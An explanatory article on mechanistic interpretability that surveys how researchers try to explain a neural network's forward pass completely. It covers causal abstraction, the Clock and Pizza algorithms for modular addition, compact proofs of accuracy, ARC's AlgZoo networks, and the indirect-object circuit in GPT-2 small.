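# Explaining a neural network's forward pass completely, at several levels of abstraction

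## What a complete explanation of a forward pass would contain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numerical settings, called weights, which a training procedure finds by repeated adjustment. A forward pass is one run of the network, which turns an input into an output through a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). Anyone who has the weights can compute every intermediate number in the run, but those numbers alone do not explain why the model predicted one token and not another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for the explanation inside the network. Its most ambitious form tries to explain the whole forward pass, from the weights up to a description that a person can reason with.

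### Origin of the goal

The goal of explaining a network completely took its present form in March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues asked in *Zoom In* what would happen if someone spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron of a network and its connections. Most earlier work had looked for simple explanations of a network's overall behaviour. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and reported neurons that detect curves, wheels or dog heads, connected by weights that show how later detectors build on earlier ones. For instance, the strong positive weights into a curve detector lie along a curve, so the neuron responds when simpler detectors have found a matching tangent at each point. They called their general claims speculative but proposed a test. A person who understands a piece of a network should be able to predict what changes when someone edits its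 weights. They also hoped that, with enough effort, statements about a whole model would break down into statements about such pieces.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this research to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They compared the work to turning a compiled program, a file of machine instructions, back into source code that people can read. Olah develops the comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*: the weights correspond to the compiled program, and the network's architecture to the machine that runs it. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out a large difference. Ordinary software is compiled from source code, but training turns an objective straight into weights, so no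 readable version ever existed. Interpretability researchers therefore have no original to compare a reconstruction with, and need other tests.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the aim in its strongest form as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. A 2025 review of the field's open problems used the name "mechanistic interpretability" for work on the mechanisms behind generalization, meaning a network's behaviour on inputs that were not in its training data. Researchers have disagreed about whether a complete specification is achievable, or worth the effort, since the aim was first proposed.

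### How a transformer produces its output

A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the text. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as that token's vector. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

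A standard layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. Each head scores the current position and every earlier one, mixes their contents in proportion to the scores, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of positions is separable from the choice of what to copy, and that the heads in a layer work independently, each adding its own term. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a non-linear function, and adds its own vector to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

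The residual stream has few dimensions compared with how much the layers write into it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count a hundred times as many neurons in the preceding layers as dimensions to carry their results.

### Five levels of description

One can describe the same forward pass in several vocabularies. The table shows five of them for an example network that adds three numbers.

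| Level | What it describes | In a network that adds a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | The fixed parameters, and the numbers they produce on one input | Every matrix entry and every intermediate value |
| Units | The smallest parts of the explanation: neurons, features, attention heads or parameter components | A direction in one layer that tracks a + b |
| Circuits | Units and the connections through which they carry out a task together | The heads that bring a and b to one position, the neurons that combine them, the path to the output |
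| Algorithm | Variables and steps, with no mention of the network's parts | Compute S = a + b, then S + c |
| Task | Which output belongs to which input | Return the sum |

Most of the difficulty starts at the level of units. A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations that represents some property of the input or the upcoming output. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. The term "feature" is widely used but not fully settled, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* calls it both central and elusive. Olah and colleagues found an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make the weights hard to interpret. If every neuron represented one feature, a researcher could label the neurons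 and interpret the weights between them. But when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

One hypothesis about why this happens is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them. *Zoom In* supports this with an example from InceptionV1, where a neuron in one layer detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal spreads over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same place. Superposition is geometrically possible because a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are nearly so. The car example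 makes it plausible in one part of one image model. Much later work builds on the hypothesis, including sparse autoencoders, which learn a separate dictionary of features from a model's activations. Research on neurons in the Qwen language models has since challenged the hypothesis.

The five levels resemble the three that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in *Vision* (1982): what a system computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and what hardware it runs on. Task and algorithm match his upper two levels fairly well. The lower levels match less well because weights, units and circuits would all count as hardware, although a feature that stands for something is already a representation. The top level is also an imperfect match, because Marr's includes the reason a computation suits its problem. A language model's basic training specifies only the prediction of tokens,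 and "adding numbers" is a researcher's name for part of the model's behaviour. The algorithm level can also be described more or less specifically. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a family of training procedures. The Adam algorithm is a more specific member of the family, and a running copy of Adam with a chosen learning rate is more specific still.

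### Why exact arithmetic falls short

Because the residual stream is a sum, it is easy to split a forward pass into parts that add up to the output. For a transformer with one layer of attention and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues rewrite the entire model T as

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A_h ⊗ (W_U W_OV,h W_E)

Here W_E turns tokens into vectors and W_U turns vectors into output scores. For each head h, A_h holds the attention scores and W_OV,h determines what the head copies. The factor to the left of ⊗ acts across positions, and the factor to the right acts on each position's vector. Id is the identity, which moves nothing between positions. The first term can predict the next token only from the present one. Each head adds patterns of the form "A appeared earlier and the present token is B, so C may come next".

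The rewriting is exact, apart from some simplifications such as its treatment of the rescaling of the stream before each layer, and every number in it has a meaning in terms of tokens. It even shows a flaw in the model. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because separate factors determine which position it attends to and what it copies. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's copying matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, who understands the procedure but can't hold all of it in their head.

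The same gap shows in deeper models. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the stream at every position into components, for example one per input token, and carries them through all the layers of a working language model. It fixes the attention scores at their values from the ordinary run, so each head applies the same linear map to every component. It also fixes the MLP activations and divides each neuron's output among the components, using a softmax over how strongly each component feeds the neuron. At every layer, the components sum to the model's actual hidden state.

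The attributions are useful for finding misleading tokens in a prompt. On a set of factual prompts, adding false information cut the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 57.52% to 10.16%. Masking the tokens that DePass identified as misleading raised it back to 43.13%, compared with 25.68% for an earlier masking method. But the exact sum doesn't show that softmax divides a neuron's output correctly, because any shares that add up to one, including equal shares, would reproduce the hidden state just as well. The decomposition also freezes the attention scores, so it leaves out why a head attended where it did. When the model completes a sentence with "Germany", DePass assigns 5.27 to the token "capital" and 3.48 to "Berlin", but it doesn't explain how the network gets from those tokens to "Germany".

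### What completeness requires

A complete explanation must be faithful. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, run in place of the model, reproduces what the model does. Researchers usually test it by ablation, in which they set a unit's contribution to zero or to an average and see what depends on it. If a circuit is supposed to carry out a task alone, the model should still perform the task when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Olah and colleagues ran a more demanding test on their curve detectors. They set all the weights by hand according to their understanding of the algorithm, and the artificial detectors behaved much like the originals.

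The same case shows why an explanation needs coverage as well as faithfulness. Coverage of inputs is the share of possible inputs, or of the model's behaviour, for which the explanation holds. Olah and colleagues had seven lines of evidence about the curve detectors and still could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus activated them. Coverage of internal computation is how much of the network's internal activity the explanation accounts for, and they conceded that many smaller weights had no known role. An explanation can have high coverage of one kind and low coverage of the other. For example, a circuit may be right about every sentence of a certain form but cover a tiny fraction of the network.

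Researchers who can't explain a whole network in full detail can explain part of it in detail or all of it coarsely. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, a blog post, calls these subset and quotient explanations, after two ways of making a set smaller in mathematics. It compares the first to a chapter of a book and the second to a summary of the whole book. A circuit for one kind of sentence is a subset explanation. The familiar account of image classifiers, with edges and curves in early layers and whole objects in late ones, is a quotient explanation. An explanation can be both detailed and complete only when the subset grows to include almost everything the network does, as in the post's example of a small network trained on modular addition.

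An explanation must also be brief. A copy of the weights is perfectly faithful and covers everything, but it fails this requirement and explains nothing. But making an explanation shorter can also make it less faithful. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that carries out a simple algorithm except on one pair of inputs, where it goes wrong. Adding the exception to the algorithm makes it match the network better, while the original is shorter and lets a researcher call the odd case an error. No formula determines how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, so an explanation needs to report both. Geiger and colleagues also give a reason beyond convenience to favour short algorithms. Networks that generalize well seem to find compact solutions, so a compact description is more likely to hold on new inputs.

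### Testing the links between levels

A complete explanation must also justify the links between its levels. If a researcher believes that a network stores some quantity at a certain place, the easy check is a probe, a small model trained to read the quantity off the activations there. But *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a probe can succeed on a representation that has no effect on the network's behaviour. To find out whether the network uses the quantity, the researcher has to change it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example, a Boolean network whose output on the input (false, true) is −1.2, which counts as false. Changing one hidden value from −0.34 to 1.34 makes the output 0.48, which counts as true. Setting the corresponding variable to true in the Boolean model also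 changes its output from false to true.

An interchange intervention replaces a value in a run on one input with the value from the same place in a run on another input. The network therefore does produce the inserted value on some input, whereas ablation may insert a zero or an average that no input would ever produce there. The combination of the inserted value with the rest of the run can still be new.

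Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when interventions on a simple algorithm and on the network it describes have matching effects. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, it takes two maps: τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, and Run the values that all variables take when the computation is done. Then for every permitted intervention i

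τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

A researcher can intervene in the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both methods must give the same result.

Their hand-built example decides whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, which is true if both pairs match or both are mismatched. The algorithm has seven variables: four inputs, one variable each for "the first two match" and "the last two match", and the answer. The network has thirteen variables. Two of its hidden units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero, so the units are equal exactly when the two inputs are equal. The map τ sets "the first two match" to true when these units are equal and to false otherwise. Four units in the next layer correspond to nothing in the algorithm, which is allowed as long as the effects still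 match.

For example, suppose a network takes in a, b and c and outputs their sum, and a researcher proposes that certain activations store S = a + b. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6. The researcher runs the network on (4, 1, 0), where S is 5, copies those activations into the base run, and lets that run finish. To pass the test, the network must output 5 + 3 = 8, which is not the correct sum for either input. If the activations had no influence, the output would stay at 6. If they stored the full sum, it would be 5, and if they stored only a, it would be 9. One swap does not rule out every alternative, however, because activations that stored a + c would give 4 + 2 = 6, the same output as activations with no influence.

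Researchers run many swaps and report the share whose result the algorithm predicts, called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that gets all four possible inputs right but scores 81.25% on this measure. The proposed algorithm has two internal variables, and each allows 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of them. Checking only the network's answers would not have revealed these disagreements.

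*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the measure to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, as it adds three numbers from 1 to 10. The researchers compare rival accounts of how far the addition has progressed at each layer, rather than assuming one algorithm in advance. In these accounts, all three numbers are still separate, one of the three possible pairs has been summed, or the whole sum is complete. Each account gets its own score at each layer, which shows when an account is only partly right.

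The quantity need not be stored in particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues report finding no match between algorithm variables and groups of neurons in a network trained on the matching-pairs task, but a match appeared when they rotated the activation space, which means looking along directions that combine neurons. Distributed alignment search automates this step. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the language model Llama, describes the method as learning which few directions in an activation vector to swap so that the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. However, if the map between network and algorithm is unrestricted, every algorithm of suitable size that solves the task counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. Directions found on a narrow set of inputs may also carry the variable only on those inputs. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a matching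 algorithm is a good explanation only when it also helps predict the network's behaviour on inputs not yet observed.

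## Modular addition: a small network explained from weights to algorithm

Modular addition is addition in which the count starts again from zero at a fixed limit, as the hours do on a clock face. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They worked out from the weights how one of them finds the answer. This network has roughly 227,000 weights but only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can check a claim about it on every input.

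The network has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its input is the three tokens a, b and =, and it gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. The weights are easier to analyse because Nanda and colleagues left out the usual rescaling of the residual stream. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

### From the embeddings to the answer

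The first sign of structure was in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each of the 113 numbers. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to it, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network used five of them: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these, the vector of a number n contains cos(w_k n) and sin(w_k n), where w_k = 2πk/113, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding 1 to n moves the point by k/113 of a full turn, and 113 such steps return it to its start, just as adding 1 to a number 113 times modulo 113 gives the same number.

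To add two numbers, the network then has to add two angles. Two standard identities turn this into multiplication:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP compute these products together. Two of the heads each output approximately a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. They can do this because a head's attention to a token varies periodically with the inputs, and the head multiplies what it copies by that attention. The other two heads mostly enlarge the embeddings. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a quadratic formula at one frequency also explains more than 85% of the variance in activation across inputs.

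The last step compares the sum with every candidate answer c. The matrix that leads from the neurons to the logits has, to a close approximation, only ten active directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. It uses a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The logit for c is then approximately a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies. All five cosines equal 1 if c is the right answer, but for a wrong answer they take different values and partly cancel.

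The table shows the calculation for a = 100 and b = 50, with angles in units of 1/113 of a full turn. For simplicity, it weights all frequencies equally, although the trained network weights them somewhat differently.

| Frequency k | Angle of 100 | Angle of 50 | Angle of the sum | Score of 37 | Score of 38 | Score of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | 22 | 66 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 110 | 55 | 52 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
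| 41 | 32 | 16 | 48 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 19 | 66 | 85 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | | | | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, for example, the cosine identity gives −0.77 × 0.34 − 0.64 × 0.94 = −0.86, which is the cosine of 66/113 of a turn. The number 37 has the same angle, since 14 × 37 = 518 leaves a remainder of 66 when divided by 113. The last column shows why the network needs several frequencies. Frequency 14 alone barely separates 37 from 45, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, one short of the 113 in a full turn, but frequencies 35 and 52 rule 45 out.

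### How much of the network the formula covers

Nanda and colleagues fitted the five-term formula to the network's roughly 1.4 million logits, which cover all inputs and candidate answers, and found that it explains 95% of their variance. They also checked the preceding step, the MLP's activations. Along each of the ten directions that the output matrix uses, a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the activations.

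They then ran ablations to see whether the network depends on these parts. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. Replacing the 433 neurons with the quadratic formulas that closely approximate them raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

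The simplified network does better than the original, apparently because the parts outside the formula are leftovers that slightly disturb the right answer. This is strong evidence that the formula describes how the network solves the task, but it also means that the formula and the network are different functions. Predicting the network's small errors as well as its answers would require the other 5% of the variance.

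The explanation also helped clear up a puzzle about training. These networks first memorize the training pairs and do badly on all others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on unseen pairs rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities through training: the loss with only the five frequencies left in the logits, and the loss on the training pairs with those five removed. Both showed the circuit forming between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary test loss stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorized solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures. However, researchers can define them only after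 working out the finished circuit.

### A second algorithm for the same task

A network can perform modular addition perfectly without using this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. The other had its attention fixed at a constant value, so its heads could only add the two embeddings, not multiply them. Both placed the numbers on circles. The standard network then used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call Clock. The network with constant attention used a different one, which they call Pizza.

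The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. In coordinates, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

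The first factor can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre, so the network needs an absolute value. Its neurons can compute one easily because they apply ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logit is then |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Clock formula multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

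This extra factor distinguishes the two algorithms. It is zero when a and b lie opposite each other, as 5 and 11 do on a clock face, because their midpoint is then the centre, which lies on every line. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the embeddings of the constant-attention network and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, the network got 32.8% of the pairs right and failed at particular distances between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With six circles, it got all of them right.

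When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs, the networks changed from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks needed stronger attention to change. But most networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers they trained met their strict criterion for circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these algorithms for later work. The network that Nanda and colleagues explained is therefore only one example of what training on this task can produce, so researchers need to check each new network separately.

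### How the neurons do their part

Neither study explained how the MLP carries out its step. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed the output by running every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights of Pizza networks, where the MLP has to double the frequency, turning an angle of w(a+b)/2 into w(a+b).

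They found that nearly every neuron works at one main frequency and has a phase φ, a fixed shift of the wave that it receives. The neuron's effect on the logits is also a wave, and its shift is almost exactly 2φ. The phases of the neurons at one frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many such neurons, their sum would become an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

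A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, its weights set the width, and its activation helps determine the height. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

Across the whole network, the Clock formula fitted the logits better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this difference to something the Pizza account had missed, a weaker second wave in most neurons at twice the main frequency. This second wave helps most where a and b lie nearly opposite each other and the Pizza logits are too weak to separate the answers. Zhong and colleagues had noticed paired circles of this kind in their network but judged that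 the second circle of each pair mattered little to the final predictions.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks that differed only in their random starting point. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output. These 100 networks contained 358 sets of neurons, one for each main frequency in each network, and in 82% of the sets all the measured errors were below 10%. The integral therefore describes most but not all Pizza networks, and it doesn't directly cover the original network of Nanda and colleagues, where the attention varies with the input.

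### Rival accounts of group multiplication

The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse. In more complicated groups, such as the group of all rearrangements of five objects, the result can depend on the order in which two elements are combined.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the Fourier account to such groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. A rotation by the angle wa is the simplest case. The account explained 95% to 98% of the variance in the logits of four networks trained on addition modulo 113, but only 46% to 68% for three networks trained on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, although these networks also solved their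 task almost without error.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposes a different explanation, based on cosets. A coset is the set formed by combining one fixed element of a group with every member of a smaller group inside it. For example, all rearrangements that move the first object to the third place form a coset. If a network detects that one rearrangement moves the first object to the third place and that the next moves whatever is in the third place to the fourth, it can work out where the first object ends up without multiplying matrices. With enough facts of this kind, it can identify the whole result.

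The two accounts may be closer than they seem. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) describe a circuit based on ρ-sets, where ρ is the usual symbol for a representation. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. The group elements that send one of these vectors to another form a coset, so the same weights can be described in terms of either representations or cosets. Two different explanations had already seemed convincing for similar networks, so a good fit was weak evidence for a third. Wu and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which requires the explanation to help prove something about the network.

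### Proofs that depend on the explanation

Running a small network on every possible input always proves how accurate it is, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't require understanding the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned that someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove its accuracy with less computation. For example, if someone knows that part of the network doesn't matter, their proof can bound that part's effect once instead of computing it for each input.

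Each of their proofs consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is a lower bound on the true accuracy. The length of the proof is essentially the number of operations the program performs. For the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out, the program assumes the values that would reduce accuracy the most, which Gross and colleagues describe as a worst-case form of ablation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations from any source, because the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

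Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 transformers with one attention head and no MLP, which had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows five of them, with averages over all 151 networks. The last column gives the number of free parameters that still have to be looked up in a proof because the explanation does not determine them.

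| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the rule that larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Use a cheaper bound on the attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

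The second strategy shows how an explanation saves work. Because of how attention mixes its inputs, if the network is right about certain simpler sequences made from four numbers, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the original four. The proof therefore has far fewer cases to check. It needs about four million times fewer operations, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

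After that, each further reduction in operations weakens the guarantee more. The proofs at the bottom of the table need about a sixteenth as many operations as the second one, but their guarantees are much weaker. Proofs of similar length can also give different guarantees. Those in the third and fourth rows take about the same number of operations, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. It uses the fact that some quantities in the network hardly vary, and treats their average and their variation separately. Gross and colleagues also compared networks under proofs of the same length. The more closely a network's attention scores followed the simple rule, the tighter the bound tended to be.

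The hardest problem was noise, even though the simple rule is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern in the product of matrices that gives the attention scores. Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. If so, the difficulty would grow with every layer.

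Yip and colleagues had the same problem with their integral. They could bound its error without running the network on every input, using a calculation whose length grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and candidate answers. For the network with actual errors of 3% to 5%, the proven limits were between 48% and 70%. Any limit under 100% shows that the explanation contributes something. They attribute the gap to rectangles that are too wide in one place and too narrow next to it. The resulting errors partly cancel, but they could not compute this cancellation efficiently. A loose bound can therefore mean that an explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a good way to use it in a proof.

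### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work on compact proofs, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest one it had seriously tried to understand had 432 parameters, and that attempt had failed.

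ARC defines an explanation as an estimate of the network's performance derived from its structure rather than from trying out examples. The easier standard for judging an explanation is whether its estimate is closer to the true accuracy than one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. The harder standard, called surprise accounting, counts in bits every coincidence in the weights that the explanation requires checking, plus whatever is still surprising about the accuracy. ARC considers the network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network during training.

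The smallest case that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and picks the second-largest (that is, the smaller) of two numbers. It is a recurrent network, which reads one number at a time and updates a small set of neurons after each. It decides by comparing the two inputs, and the form of the comparison differs between six regions of possible inputs. The answer is always right in four of these regions. In the other two, the network multiplies the inputs by factors that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC used this difference to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation required 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions and 22 for the near-equality in the last two. ARC considers the total of 40 bits a plausible match for the optimization involved.

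In deeper networks, the number of regions grows exponentially, so they can't be checked one by one. For the network with 32 parameters, which takes three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC shortened the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights. The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that one neuron stores approximately the largest number up to the step before last, and that others store the largest number with one position left out. These quantities are useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest, which the task requires. ARC also used this principle to build its own network, which has 22 neurons and is right 99% of the time.

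But that didn't explain the trained network. ARC had made sense of only five of the 16 neurons, and most of the others have too many strong connections to separate in the same way. It also had no way to track the errors in its approximations, so it couldn't use what it knew to estimate the accuracy well. Its open challenge is to match random sampling, the easier of its two standards, on this network. ARC would also regard matching random sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection as a major breakthrough.

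A network with about 227,000 parameters has proved easier to explain than one with 432, partly because the larger network repeats a single formula at five frequencies, so a short description covers most of its weights. The two explanations also have to meet different standards. ARC asks for the network's accuracy to be derived from its weights, which Nanda and colleagues did not try to do. They showed that their formula captures 95% of the variance and that the network depends on it.

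The algorithm in a hand-designed network can be easier to recognize, even if the network is far bigger. The trading firm Jane Street published such a network as a puzzle, and its article *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a student called Alex solved it. The network returned 0 for almost every input, and all its weights were whole numbers. From the last two layers, Alex worked out that it compares a 16-byte result with a stored value. He then reduced a graph of around two million nodes to 75,000 by merging those that only passed a value along, but solver programs still could not find an input with a nonzero output. A pattern in the layer sizes, repeated 32 times, led him to suspect a hash function, which is easy to run but very hard to reverse. He compared the network's output with several common hash functions, and MD5 matched. He later linked the network's neurons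 to the variables of MD5 and found a mistake, unknown to the designers, that makes the network return wrong hashes for inputs longer than 32 characters. He still could not reverse the hash, and he found the answer, a pair of English words, by trying combinations from a large word list.

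## Indirect objects in GPT-2 small: a circuit and the algorithm it is said to run

Unlike the networks that add numbers, which learned only one task, GPT-2 small learned to predict ordinary text, so a researcher who wants to explain it in detail has to pick out one behaviour first. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The paper gives a subset explanation, one that covers only sentences of this kind.

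The sentences came from 15 templates filled with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. The main measure is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. But the right name had an average probability of only 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce either one.

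### Tracing the answer back through the heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. To explain the choice of name, Wang and colleagues had to find out which of the 144 heads matter and which heads feed which others. Ordinary ablation is a poor tool for the second task, because removing a head changes everything that comes after it. They introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head on one chosen receiver while blocking its influence through other heads. The receiver can be a later head or the final logits. The method takes four runs:

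1. Run the model on the original sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Do the same with a sentence from the same template that has three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to".
3. Run the original sentence again, but take the sending head's output from the second run and hold all other heads at their original values. Record what would now reach the receiver.
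4. Run the original sentence a last time with that value inserted at the receiver, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

The sentence with unrelated names has the same grammar but no repeated name, so the swap removes little besides the information that identifies the answer. A large drop in the logit difference means the path carries some of that information.

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero), which they called name movers, had the largest positive effect. At the final word, "to", these heads give 59% of their attention to Mary on average. They also copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed names through the heads' copying matrices, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other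 heads attend to names in the same way but lower the scores of those names. The researchers speculated that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it makes a mistake.

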